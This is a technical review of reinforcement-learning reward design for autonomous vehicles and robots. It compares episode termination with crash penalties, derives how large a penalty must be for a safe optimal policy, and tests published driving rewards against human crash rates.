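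With unlimited time and no discounting, a vehicle that waits always reaches its goal, while one that overtakes at every step succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. With one place and one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and waiting only 50 per cent. A collision at that point forfeits no future reward, since the episode is about to end anyway. The agent that could observe the remaining time learned to adjust its risk in this way. Unlike termination, a crash penalty would still count on the last step, and any penalty above 3 would make waiting the better choice.

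### Racing without a crash penalty

Some designers leave out the crash penalty on purpose. Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, trained a simulated racing car with a reward of five times the square of its throttle setting, which ran from 0 to 1. The only explicit penalty was for steering from one extreme to the other in a single step. Touching the track boundary ended the episode. The researchers argue that a crash penalty makes cars timid, whereas with termination, a car's only reason to stay on the track is to keep driving fast.

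They put the cost of a crash at about 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for their discount factor of 0.99. Because they multiply the throttle reward by five, it can reach 500. To test their argument, they also trained a car with an added penalty of 1 per collision and compared average lap times at the low speed used in training:

| Reward | Training track | New track 1 | New track 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination only | 52.33 s | 33.53 s | 23.61 s |
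| Termination and a penalty of 1 | 53.63 s | 37.53 s (one lap of ten) | No laps |

The researchers take this as evidence that the penalty made the car conservative. But a penalty of 1 adds only 0.2 per cent to the loss of 500 from ending the episode, so it should hardly change the best policy. It is also unclear why a slightly more cautious car would fail to complete laps. The lap times appear to come from one trained policy for each reward. If so, chance differences between training runs explain the result at least as well.

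The group's earlier work doesn't settle the question either. *AutoVRL* (2023) subtracted 50 whenever the car came too close to an obstacle, and the car avoided collisions but took the longer route around the outside of bends. *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that penalising collisions and closeness to the boundary led to excessive wall avoidance, and that termination alone worked better in simulation. Both rewards also penalised proximity, which could by itself explain the longer route and the wall avoidance.

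The 2026 car crashed 15,747 times during training, all in simulation. The researchers then ran the policy on a one-tenth-scale car without further training. On three new indoor tracks, its average lap times were 9.1 to 9.6 seconds, compared with 10.3 to 10.8 for a human driver and 12.4 to 12.8 for a conventional controller. A policy can therefore learn to race a real car without receiving a crash penalty. The hardware tests did not include a car trained with a crash penalty, so they don't show whether leaving it out helped.

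Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same reward to teach a car to avoid other vehicles. The car shared a simulated track with 15 racing cars, and hitting one ended the episode without a penalty. One policy drove in the same direction as the other cars, and a second drove against them. On hardware, each policy had to avoid another small car at an intersection, at 1 metre per second. The baseline was a controller that repeatedly plans a short path using a simplified model of the car. Each number below is out of ten trials.

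| Controller | Other car from the right | Head-on | Other car from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning baseline | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Trained in the direction of traffic | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Trained against traffic | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The differences in the side-on tests are one trial each and could easily be chance. Training against traffic probably helped in head-on encounters, but the better policy still crashed in 9 of 30 trials at walking pace. The reward function may be part of the reason, because it rewards throttle but not stopping, which is often the right response at an intersection. Both learned policies relied on termination, so the experiment does not compare it with a crash penalty.

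### Ending the run only for some drivers

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) combines a penalty with termination. In self-play, one policy controls many vehicles at once and learns from their encounters with one another. Each simulated vehicle gets a random weight, w, between 0 and 1, which the policy receives as an input. The penalty for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second is w(1 + 0.1v), and the collision ends the vehicle's run only if w is at least 0.5. Collisions with the edge of the road follow the same rule, with a separate weight. When a run times out, after 20, 30 or 40 seconds, the learner still bootstraps.

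Vehicles are given different collision weights to fill the roads with different kinds of drivers, some of which largely ignore collisions. The researchers justify ending the episode by arguing that a real drive ends after a collision. Termination creates a jump in the total loss from a crash. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle with a weight of 0.49 loses 0.98 and continues driving. One with a weight of 0.5 loses 1.0 and all the reward it would have received later. Each waypoint on its route gives a reward of 0.25, so a vehicle with four waypoints ahead could lose about another 1.0.

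Sisask and colleagues found that vehicles with very low weights hit the edge of the road more often, but the frequency levelled off at a weight of about 0.25 and stayed the same above that. If termination were a strong extra deterrent, the frequency should have fallen further at 0.5. The penalty alone had probably removed most of the crashes that a driver could avoid. Without a run in which no collision ended the episode, it is hard to say what termination contributed. In collisions between vehicles, 49 per cent involved at least one vehicle with a weight below 0.1, although such vehicles would be present in only 19 per cent of random pairs.

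For testing, the researchers set every weight to its maximum, so the policy drove as if a crash would end the run. On three sets of CARLA routes, the better of their two models hit 15 vehicles and one pedestrian, a collision record broadly similar to that of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. Its overall score was far lower than Gigaflow's, mainly because it ran red lights and left its route. In another simulator, Waymax, it collided in 2.2 per cent of recorded traffic scenes, compared with 0.43 per cent for Gigaflow. The group hopes to use such a policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, but still considers its collision rate too high and has not yet tested it on a real car.

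### When can a designer drop the penalty?

Elle Miller (2026), in *The art of robot reinforcement learning*, advises designers to avoid penalties where possible. She had subtracted 10 from the reward whenever a simulated robot hand dropped a ball, and later concluded that this can slow learning. She recommends ending the episode instead, so the agent learns that no more reward will follow. She gives no measurements comparing the two approaches, and her tasks involve handling objects rather than driving.

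Miller's advice fits her suggestion to turn the distance to a target into a reward between 0 and 1, so that an agent earns something at every step and has a reason to keep the episode going. The racing reward also does this, apart from its rare steering penalty. If the reward subtracts the distance instead, as Hao's does, following the same advice could teach the agent to crash.

Even with positive rewards, termination teaches the agent little at first. If the example car's estimates all start at 0 and C = 0, the first crash gives a target of 0 and changes nothing. The agent has to learn that driving earns reward before it can learn that crashing is bad. A car that has never lasted more than 20 steps can expect at most about 18 from driving on, so that is the most it can expect to lose by crashing. With C = 10, the first crash lowers an estimate.

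The reward lost when a crash ends the episode also doesn't reflect how much harm the crash does. The vehicle loses the reward it would have earned afterward, whether it hits a traffic cone or a pedestrian. This loss is small when the vehicle can expect little further reward, for example in a traffic jam, although a crash there can still injure someone. In the example, driving until a crash never earns less than 0, so termination alone can never make staying parked the better choice, however dangerous the road is. A designer who wants the agent to account for harm needs an explicit penalty or some other limit on crashes.

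Ending the episode at a crash is easier to justify when a crash also ends the task. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), any collision ends a navigation test, so the learner's target for a collision includes the penalty but no later reward. The simulated robot still continues from where it hit the obstacle, up to a set number of collisions, and gathers more experience there. If a car in use will reverse and drive on after a crash, the same target leaves out reward the car can still earn, so Honda and colleagues count the value after recovery.

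## How large must the penalty be to make the best policy safe?

In the dead end, the example car did better by braking than by hitting the wall once the crash penalty exceeded about 2.03. This small penalty was enough because the car could collect only two more rewards after its last chance to brake. On a longer slide, the penalty would have to be larger, because the car would collect more rewards before crashing and the penalty would come later and count for less. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) and *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) give general formulas for how large the penalty has to be.

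### When is it too late to brake?

Thomas and colleagues illustrate irrecoverable states with two cars approaching a pedestrian at different speeds. If each car can slow by 7.5 metres per second every second and has no room to steer, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs two seconds and 15 metres to stop. At 10 metres per second, it needs less than 7 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, only the slower car can stop in time. The faster car is already in an irrecoverable state, although it hasn't hit anyone yet.

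The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Once a vehicle leaves the kernel, it will eventually crash whatever it does. A vehicle that starts in the kernel is therefore safe if its policy never takes an action that leads out of it. For the example car, the action that leads out of the kernel is to keep driving when it is 90 centimetres from the wall, two steps before impact.

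Designers rarely know exactly where the kernel ends, because that depends on the brakes, the tyres and the floor. They only have to specify what counts as a crash, and the learner can find the boundary. Suppose the example car earns nothing for driving and loses 10 for a crash. Its value is then −10 at 30 centimetres, −9.9 at 60, and 0 at 90, where it can still brake in time. The value is negative in every irrecoverable state and 0 in every viable one, so it shows which states are in the kernel. Massiani and colleagues recovered the viability kernel of a simulated satellite in this way.

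Once driving earns a reward, this clear boundary can disappear, because the car also earns the reward while it slides toward the wall. The penalty has to outweigh that reward.

### A bound based on the delay before impact

Let H be the largest number of rewards a vehicle can collect from the fatal action onward, before it crashes. H is 2 for the example car. The road car above needs two seconds to stop, so it can't slide for longer than that, and H is about 20 if it makes ten decisions a second.

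Thomas and colleagues treat a crash as a state that the vehicle never leaves and in which it receives a fixed penalty, K, at every step. With a discount factor of γ, these penalties add up to C = K/(1 − γ), so they are equivalent to a single crash penalty of C after which the episode ends.

A fatal action can at best earn the highest reward, r_max, for H steps before the charges begin. Its return is therefore at most

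[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Kγᴴ]/(1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay in the kernel for ever. At worst, it earns the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, which gives r_min/(1 − γ). Safe actions are always better if this second number is larger than the first. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) and solving for K gives

K > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

If rewards range from 0 to 1, this simplifies to K > 1/γᴴ − 1. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, K must exceed about 0.106, which corresponds to a single penalty of about 10.6. With the same γ, the single penalty must exceed about 173 when H = 100 and about 2.03 when H = 2, the latter being the same as in the dead end.

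Thomas and colleagues count H from the first irrecoverable state, and their proof leaves out the step that leads there. A designer who uses their definition should therefore add 1 to H.

The table gives the smallest sufficient single penalty for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Rewards before the crash (H) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.03 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
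| 20 | 72 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 | 105 |

When γ is close to 1, the required penalty is close to H, the total reward the vehicle can collect before it crashes. A smaller γ requires a larger penalty because discounting reduces a distant penalty more than the rewards that come before it. At γ = 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away is discounted to 0.0027 per cent of its size. The discounted rewards before it total about 10, so the penalty must be about 376,000 to outweigh them.

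Negative rewards can raise the bound much further. If rewards range from −1 to 1, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the required penalty is about 121. About 100 of that offsets the endless series of −1s that the agent could avoid by crashing. Raising γ to 0.999 gives those future losses more weight and increases the required penalty to about 1,020.

The bound is often larger than necessary because it compares the best possible fatal action with the worst possible safe one. On an open track, where braking and turning round is worth 82, the example car needs no penalty. Designers also don't usually know H. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm sets H to 10 and recalculates the penalty after each episode from the lowest and highest rewards so far. In simulation, larger penalties led to fewer failures but slower learning.

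### Does a larger penalty distort the rest of the behaviour?

Massiani and colleagues compare two versions of a task. In the first, the designer looks for the policy with the highest return among those that never crash from a viable state. In the second, the agent may use any policy but receives a penalty C for crashing. They prove that if there is an upper limit on the time between leaving the viability kernel and crashing, there is a finite penalty at or above which every best policy in the second version is also a best policy in the first.

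A policy that never crashes never incurs the penalty, so its return doesn't depend on C. A policy that leaves the kernel must incur it within a fixed time, so its return falls without limit as C grows. Once every fatal action is worse than the safe alternatives, increasing C further only lowers the values of irrecoverable states, which the best policy never visits. The proximity penalty in the doorway example is different because it also lowers the return of a robot that gets through without touching anything.

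The formula for this threshold resembles the earlier bound, but it uses the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy in place of the value of earning r_min forever. If the example car can always turn round and get going again, the threshold is negative.

One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 unit of reward per second on the shelf until it reaches a resting place at the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains reward at the same rate while it falls, then hits the floor and breaks. Suppose the drive to the far end takes five seconds and the fall takes one. Time is continuous here, so a time constant, τ (tau), replaces the discount factor. A reward τ seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value.

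| Time constant τ | Smallest sufficient penalty for breaking |
|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 27.0 |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 |
| 1.5 s | 4.2 |
| 10 s | 5.4 |
| 100 s | 5.9 |

As the robot becomes more far-sighted, the required penalty first falls, because the robot gives more weight to hitting the floor, and then rises, because it also gives more weight to the losses on the way to the far end. Without discounting, the robot would lose 5 by driving there and gain 1 by falling, so the penalty would have to exceed 6.

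Because the required penalty depends on this delay, Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one irrecoverable state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. In the example with τ = 0.25, applying the penalty and ending the episode when the robot leaves the edge reduces the required penalty from 27.0 to 0.25. Similarly, the designer of a racing car could penalise leaving the track instead of hitting the barrier behind it, provided the car can detect where the track ends.

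### How the other rewards change the required penalty

The simulated satellite must reach a particular orbit and stay there, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. Massiani and colleagues tried several rewards for this task, all with one-second steps and a discount factor of only 0.6.

| Reward for the satellite | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in the target state, 0 elsewhere | Any penalty above 0 |
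| 1 for being near the target height, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for moving fast, plus a charge for using the thruster | 136 |

With the first reward, a satellite that can't avoid failing earns nothing, so even a tiny penalty is enough. The second reward also gives credit to a satellite that is passing the target height too fast to stop. With this reward, the penalty must be more than 100, even though no single step earns more than 1. The third reward subtracts credit for the manoeuvres that would keep a satellite safe.

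Common driving rewards can also raise the required penalty. A reward for speed still rewards a car that is sliding toward a wall, while a time penalty keeps penalizing a car that has stopped safely. Adding reward in viable states or subtracting it in irrecoverable ones cannot raise the required penalty, so the researchers call these changes benign. Designers can only make them reliably if they know roughly where the viability kernel ends.

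### What the theorem assumes

Massiani and colleagues' theorem applies to deterministic dynamics, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also requires an upper limit on the time between leaving the kernel and crashing. A braking car meets this condition because it stops or hits something within a few seconds. For a balancing robot with a motor too weak to right itself, a smooth mathematical model may give no limit, because the closer the robot starts to its balance point, the longer it takes to fall. Massiani and colleagues point out that such models often predict very long delays that aren't observed in real systems.

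The basic version of the theorem also assumes that the vehicle can't recover from a crash. If it can, the penalty must also cancel the reward the vehicle earns afterwards. Suppose the example car hits the wall in the dead end and someone puts it back on the open track, where it can earn 100. The crash now helps the car escape from a place where it would otherwise earn nothing. For staying parked to be the better choice, the penalty has to exceed 2.03 + 0.99 × 100, or about 101. The researchers state that a finite penalty is still enough in such cases, because discounting limits the value of future reward.

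The theorem describes exact best policies, which a learner may not find. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration. For example, an untrained car might earn 1 per step for 20 steps and then crash, for discounted rewards of about 18.2. With a penalty of 10, which discounting reduces to 8.2, driving is still worth 10, so the car has a reason to keep practising. With a penalty of 173, driving is worth about −123. Parking then looks much better, but a car that stays parked won't learn the skilled driving that could earn 100.

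Large penalties can also make the learning problem numerically ill-conditioned, so small errors have large effects. If most returns lie between 0 and 100 and a few are near −100,000, a neural network whose error is a small fraction of the whole range can no longer distinguish a good route from a mediocre one. Small penalties can cause numerical problems too. For the satellite with no task reward and a penalty of 1, the best fatal action was worth only 0.0054 less than a safe one, so a tiny error could reverse their order.

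With a neural network, learning about irrecoverable states also changes the estimates for similar states that are still viable, so the argument that a larger penalty C leaves the values of viable states unchanged no longer holds. Massiani and colleagues consider it an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in this case. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

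### Estimating the penalty during training

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for the agent to estimate a suitable penalty while it learns the task. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes the best policies safe, whatever the task rewards are. A safe policy here is one that makes the probability of a crash as low as possible, which may still be above zero. The theory covers tasks in which every episode eventually ends, so the agent can't stay parked for ever.

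They bound this penalty using two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, measures how many steps an episode can last on average. The controllability, written here as Δ, is the smallest difference in crash probability between two policies that differ at all in this respect. By choosing a riskier policy, an agent can gain at most (r_max − r_min)D in task reward. The riskier policy also adds at least CΔ to its expected crash penalties. Choosing it can't pay off if

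C > (r_max − r_min)D/Δ.

With rewards from 0 to 1 and a diameter of 100 steps, the bound is 100 if every policy either always crashes or never does. If two policies can differ by just one percentage point in crash probability, the bound rises to 10,000.

Calculating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every problem. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek et al., 2026) describes a way to estimate a penalty from the learner's value function instead. The agent tracks its lowest and highest estimated state values and uses the difference between them as the crash penalty. If the example car's estimates range from 0 to 100, the crash penalty is 100.

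The rule adds no settings to tune and works with any base learning algorithm, but irrecoverable states could be a problem. After a crash with a penalty of 100, the estimate just before the wall moves toward −100. The range of values can then reach 200, so the next crash can carry a penalty of up to 200, which lowers the estimate again. Applied literally to the example car, the rule would keep raising the penalty, so the program would need a cap or a way to exclude such states.

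The experiments in *ROSARL* were all in simulation. In one, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. At each step, a random action replaces its chosen action with a fixed probability. Without this noise, a small penalty was enough. With more noise, the learned penalty grew and the agent took a longer route, further from the lava. Its failure rate still rose, because it started next to the lava and a random action could move it in immediately.

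The researchers also tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals without hitting hazards. They compared it with two algorithms that use a separate limit on crashes, here set to zero. Those algorithms earned high returns but crashed often, while the agent with the learned penalty crashed much less and earned lower returns. This is good evidence that the estimate can be useful beyond the small problems its proof covers, but how well it would work on a real vehicle is unknown.

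### When every action carries some risk

On hardware, tyre grip varies, sensor readings contain errors, and other road users do unexpected things. To guarantee safety, a policy must allow for every possible outcome. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* counts an action as safe only if every possible next state stays inside a set from which the agent can remain safe for ever. If the example car can slip sideways by at most 5 centimetres per step, it can meet this condition by staying further from walls. If larger slips are always possible, however unlikely, there may be no state from which it can guarantee safety. Massiani and colleagues conclude that their own definition of safety is unsuitable in that case and suggest setting a limit on risk instead.

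Limited sensors have a similar effect. At 90 centimetres from the wall, the example car might be able to stop on a dry floor but not on a wet one. If its laser scanner gives the same readings on both floors, the policy has to choose the same action for both. The outcome then looks random to the agent, even if the car's motion is predictable.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random dynamics, but it doesn't work as written. They call an action safe if the lowest achievable probability of a later crash is below some level p. Their condition on the penalty can only work if qγᴴ is larger than p, where q is the least probability that a riskier action leads to a crash within H steps. But they also note that q can't be larger than p, and γᴴ is below 1, so no positive penalty meets the condition when rewards range from 0 to 1. The difficulty is that one action may have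 a crash probability just below p and another just above it. The two actions then have almost equal expected penalties, so a small difference in reward can determine which one is optimal.

Controllability causes the same problem on a real vehicle. A car can usually reduce its crash probability by a tiny amount by driving slightly more slowly, so there is no smallest difference in crash probability between policies. Δ is then zero, and the bound gives no finite penalty. The best policy may accept a little more risk in exchange for speed, however large C is.

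Some training methods make the agent's own actions random as well. Entropy regularisation, which the SAC algorithm uses, rewards the agent for varying its actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) examines the effect of this reward when some states are forbidden. In its experiments, the best policies kept away from the edge of the viability kernel, and they stayed further away when the entropy reward was stronger. Few actions are safe near the edge, so a safe policy can't vary its actions much there. The extra distance also protects the vehicle, because it takes a longer run of bad actions to reach a forbidden state.

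The paper also proves that a penalty can approximate the version with strict constraints as closely as the designer wants. It can't match it exactly, because an entropy-regularised policy still gives every available action some probability. For example, suppose there are two actions, the fatal one is worth 10 less than the other, and the entropy reward has a weight of 1. The agent then chooses the fatal action about once in 22,000 decisions. At ten decisions per second, a car that spent all its time at the edge of the kernel would make this mistake about every 37 minutes. A larger penalty or a smaller entropy weight makes the mistake rarer. A designer can also remove this risk after training by always using the most probable action.

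Sivashangaran and colleagues' intersection tests suggest that the size of the penalty may not be the main problem on hardware. If they used the same discount factor as in their racing study, the simulated car could lose up to 500 in discounted reward by ending the episode, but at most 91 by stopping for 20 steps. In a deterministic world where the car can always brake and then drive on, the best policy would avoid every avoidable crash without any explicit penalty. Even the better policy crashed the real car in some trials. Imperfect learning and differences between the simulated and real encounters could both explain this, and a larger penalty wouldn't directly fix either.

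## How much crash risk does a given penalty accept?

When every action carries some risk of a crash, the agent trades off the reward for progress against the penalty C times the probability of a crash. The size of C relative to that reward therefore determines how many crashes the agent will accept over a given distance.

### The exchange rate between distance and crashes

Suppose a car earns a reward of 10 for each 1 km trip, spread evenly along the route, and 0 for parking. If it crashes halfway, it has earned 5 and loses the crash penalty C, for a total of 5 − C. Rewards are not discounted in this example.

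If a share p of all trips succeeds, driving and parking have the same expected return when

10p + (1 − p)(5 − C) = 0.

This works out at p/(1 − p) = (C − 5)/10 successful trips for every crash. Each successful trip covers 1 km and the trip with the crash covers half a kilometre, so the car drives

(C − 5)/10 + 0.5 = C/10 km per crash.

This crash rate is the reward function's indifference point, above which a car scores worse than a parked one. With C = 100, it is one crash per 10 km. An indifference point of one crash per million kilometres requires C = 10 million.

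The small example car earns a reward of 1 for every 30 cm at full speed, so with a crash penalty of C = 10 its indifference point is one crash every 3 metres. In the dead end, a penalty just above 2.03 was enough, but only because the car could avoid that crash with certainty.

Discounting does not move the indifference point if parking earns 0 and the car has the same reward and the same risk at every step. Let h be the probability that a step ends in a crash, which also ends the episode. The value of driving is then

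V = [(1 − h) − hC]/[1 − γ(1 − h)].

The denominator is always positive, so γ changes the size of V but not its sign. Driving is better than parking whenever 1 − h is greater than hC.

The indifference point is the crash rate above which parking scores better than driving. It doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, because a car already below that rate still earns more by crashing less. The same exchange rate between reward and crashes applies to smaller decisions. With C = 100, a faster line that earns an extra 0.1 per kilometre raises the expected return as long as it adds less than one crash per 1,000 km.

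### Two tests of published reward functions

Knox and colleagues used this reasoning to test reward functions for autonomous driving. Their first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. If the reward function also ranks the parked car higher, they calculate its indifference point in a second test and compare it with how often people crash.

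They applied the tests to the ten papers they had examined closely, which date from 2017 to 2020. A collision appeared to be impossible in one of them. Of the other nine reward functions, seven gave the crash a higher return than parking. One of the seven was for a racing video game, and the researchers say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

The other two ranked parking above the crash, but their indifference points were one crash per 0.11 km and one per 1.02 km. For comparison, the researchers estimated a crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's usual rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as these drivers would have.

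Of the nine, the reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gives 1 per metre of progress. By Knox and colleagues' account, it subtracts only 0.00002 for a crash that causes total damage, and another 2 if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane. The 2018 system CIRL subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, but it adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second, so at 60 km/h the car earns 100 in less than 0.2 seconds. The two that passed the first test were a system for crossing intersections and LeTS-Drive, which drives through crowds.

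| Reward function | Parked | Crash halfway | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Intersection crossing | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The full formula gives −2,342, and this is the value that leads to their 1.02 km.)

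LeTS-Drive gives no reward for arriving, so its car's only incentive to drive is the penalty of 0.1 for every tenth of a second before it arrives. The calculation assumes that a parked car waits for 120 seconds. With a 60-second wait and the same crash penalty, the indifference point would rise from 1.02 km to about 3.2 km per crash. Time penalties can also make crashing the better choice. Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of a car that scores higher by driving into a stationary obstacle than by waiting behind it.

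To calculate these returns, Knox and colleagues usually assumed a 1 km route where a paper gave no length, and they assumed close to the best possible rewards for the parts of a trip without a crash. This makes driving look more attractive than it would be for a mediocre policy, but most of the margins are too wide for that to matter. In CIRL, for example, the car earns 18,000 before it crashes and loses 1,100 for the crash. The factor of 2,000 is only a rough guide, because the human figures count crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may count any contact.

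### Newer reward functions

Two later papers describe their rewards fully enough for the same tests. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated road users on recorded traffic scenes that last nine seconds. An agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road. There are no other rewards, and the episode continues after a crash. An agent that collides once on every trip but still reaches its goal would therefore earn 0.25 per trip, which is more than it would get for staying parked.

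If a crash did end the trip halfway, as in Knox and colleagues' tests, the indifference point would be 0.75 successful trips per crash. At an average speed of 10 metres per second, a trip is 90 metres long, so this is about one crash per 110 metres.

Cornelisse and colleagues cite two 2023 studies for human crash rates, which give one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The penalty would have to be about 275,000 instead of 0.75 to put the indifference point at the San Francisco rate.

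The second reward comes from *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026), which trained a car to follow routes in CARLA. The penalty for a crash is 60. On the longest routes, 100 to 150 metres, a car that follows a straight road at the target speed earns about 2.6 per step, at twenty steps a second, so it makes up the penalty in a little over a second. Crashing halfway along a 100-metre route gives a return of about 340. A parked car lined up with the route gets at most 1 per step, and the program ends the episode after 130 steps, so parking gives a return of no more than 130. The reward function fails the first test, as most of those from 2017 to 2020 did.

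Designers still seem to choose such weights by trial and error. *SceneFactory* (2026) describes a driving simulator that gives a reward of 45 for arrival and subtracts 6 for a collision, and reports that tuning the weights took extensive iteration.

The trained cars drove much better than these rewards required. In new scenes, 0.44 per cent of Cornelisse and colleagues' agents collided. Trips were 90 metres long, so this is roughly one collision per 20 km, a rate nearly 200 times lower than at the indifference point. Saleem and Kim's car reached its goal in 99 of 100 tests in the town where it had trained, although there was no other traffic.

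Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system on which Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward, is an even stronger example. In their version, with every weight at its maximum, the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is 2.0, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. Waypoints are about five seconds apart, so a car at that speed earns this reward in about 400 metres. Yet Gigaflow's cars reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. If Gigaflow's weights were similar, a penalty this small relative to the waypoint reward did not stop its cars from becoming very good at avoiding crashes.

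Even a small penalty can make a car avoid crashes, because avoiding one often delays it only slightly. A car that brakes for an obstacle loses a few seconds and then drives on. The exchange rate between crashes and progress matters more when safety and progress conflict. Knox and colleagues give the example of people who decide not to drive in severe weather. A car with an indifference point of one crash per 400 metres would set off in almost any weather.

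### Why a realistic penalty can stop a car from learning

If these penalties are too small, they could be increased. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a realistic penalty would make an untrained agent stop moving, just as a penalty of 173 made parking look better than driving for the untrained car. Stopping would be appropriate in that case, because the agent's current policy wouldn't be safe enough.

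In the example with 1 km trips, driving earns 10 per kilometre minus C times the number of crashes per kilometre:

| How often the car crashes | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 2 km | 5 | −40 | −4,999,990 |
| Once per 20 km | 9.5 | 5 | −499,990 |
| Once per 2,000 km | 10.0 | 9.95 | −4,990 |
| Once per 2 million km | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5 |

With C = 10 million, a car that improves from one crash per 2 km to one per 20 km avoids 90 per cent of its losses. Parking avoids all of them and is much easier to learn. Once the car has parked, it gets no more practice, a failure known as the freezing problem.

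Only a few experiments vary the penalty and measure its effect on both safety and task performance. *OptLayer* (2017) compared four penalty sizes for a simulated robot arm over 15,000 training episodes. With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. Its best strategy was to rush to the target, collect the reward for being close, and possibly hit the obstacle to start a new episode. With a penalty of 1,000, it collided less but also explored less.

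*Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) varied the collision penalty for simulated pedestrians and measured how often they reached their destinations and how much energy they used. The pedestrians arrived reliably with a penalty of about 0.05 and did worse when it was much larger or smaller. A penalty that is too small also hurts progress, because collisions knock pedestrians off course. But the best penalty for arriving may be too small to reflect how bad a collision is.

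Even a small penalty can reduce collisions. In *The One RING* (2024), a system for indoor robots of many shapes, the only consequence of a collision was at first lost time. Adding a penalty of 0.1 reduced the collision rate from 7.77 to 4.03 per cent and raised the share of runs without any collision from 46.9 to 60.6 per cent.

Whether a large crash penalty makes an agent freeze also depends on the reward for standing still. Hao's simulated arm loses reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the target, so it keeps losing reward if it stops short. A penalty for waiting would discourage a car from freezing in the same way, but as LeTS-Drive shows, it also raises the crash risk at which moving still scores better than waiting.

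A car may stop too much for reasons other than the crash penalty. Sisask and colleagues' policy, with all its weights at their maximum, got stuck in 17 per cent of CARLA test scenarios. Sometimes it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, and neither would give way. It also stopped in tight turns that it had room to complete, possibly because it had never seen such turns in training. Testing the same policy with lower collision weights would help to separate the penalty's effect from these other possible causes.

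### Raising the penalty during training

Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid freezing. One is to start with a policy that already drives reasonably well. With C = 100 in the table, a car that starts at one crash per 20 km can learn, while one that starts at one crash per 2 km would park.

The other is to start with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves. They insist that the true reward should stay fixed, because how bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the car drives. The smaller penalty is temporary shaping, and once the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy is the one the designer intended.

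In the example, driving is worthwhile only while the penalty C is less than ten times the number of kilometres the car drives per crash. At one crash per 2 km, C has to stay below 20, and at one per 2,000 km, below 20,000. If C rises on a fixed schedule, it can exceed this limit before the car has improved enough, and the car then stops driving halfway through training. Increases in C should therefore depend on the measured crash rate.

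This limit also applies to the last increase. Before C reaches 10 million, the car must already average a million kilometres per crash, having learned to do so under a smaller penalty. Gigaflow's result suggests this is possible in simulation. But someone has to measure the crash rate before each increase, and at one crash per million kilometres, even 3 million kilometres of test driving would produce only about three crashes.

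*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) uses a schedule of this kind. As a training variable, ρ, rises from 0 to 1, the program multiplies the collision and off-road penalties by

1 + (λ − 1)ρ,

where λ is a number above 1, and multiplies the progress reward by 1 − ρ. If λ were 10, then halfway through the schedule the penalty would be 5.5 times its initial size and the progress reward half of its own. A crash would therefore cost 11 times as much progress as at the start. By the end, the progress reward is zero, and the car's main reason to drive is the reward for reaching its goal. The idea is that progress rewards help beginners discover how to get somewhere, and that penalties matter more once they can.

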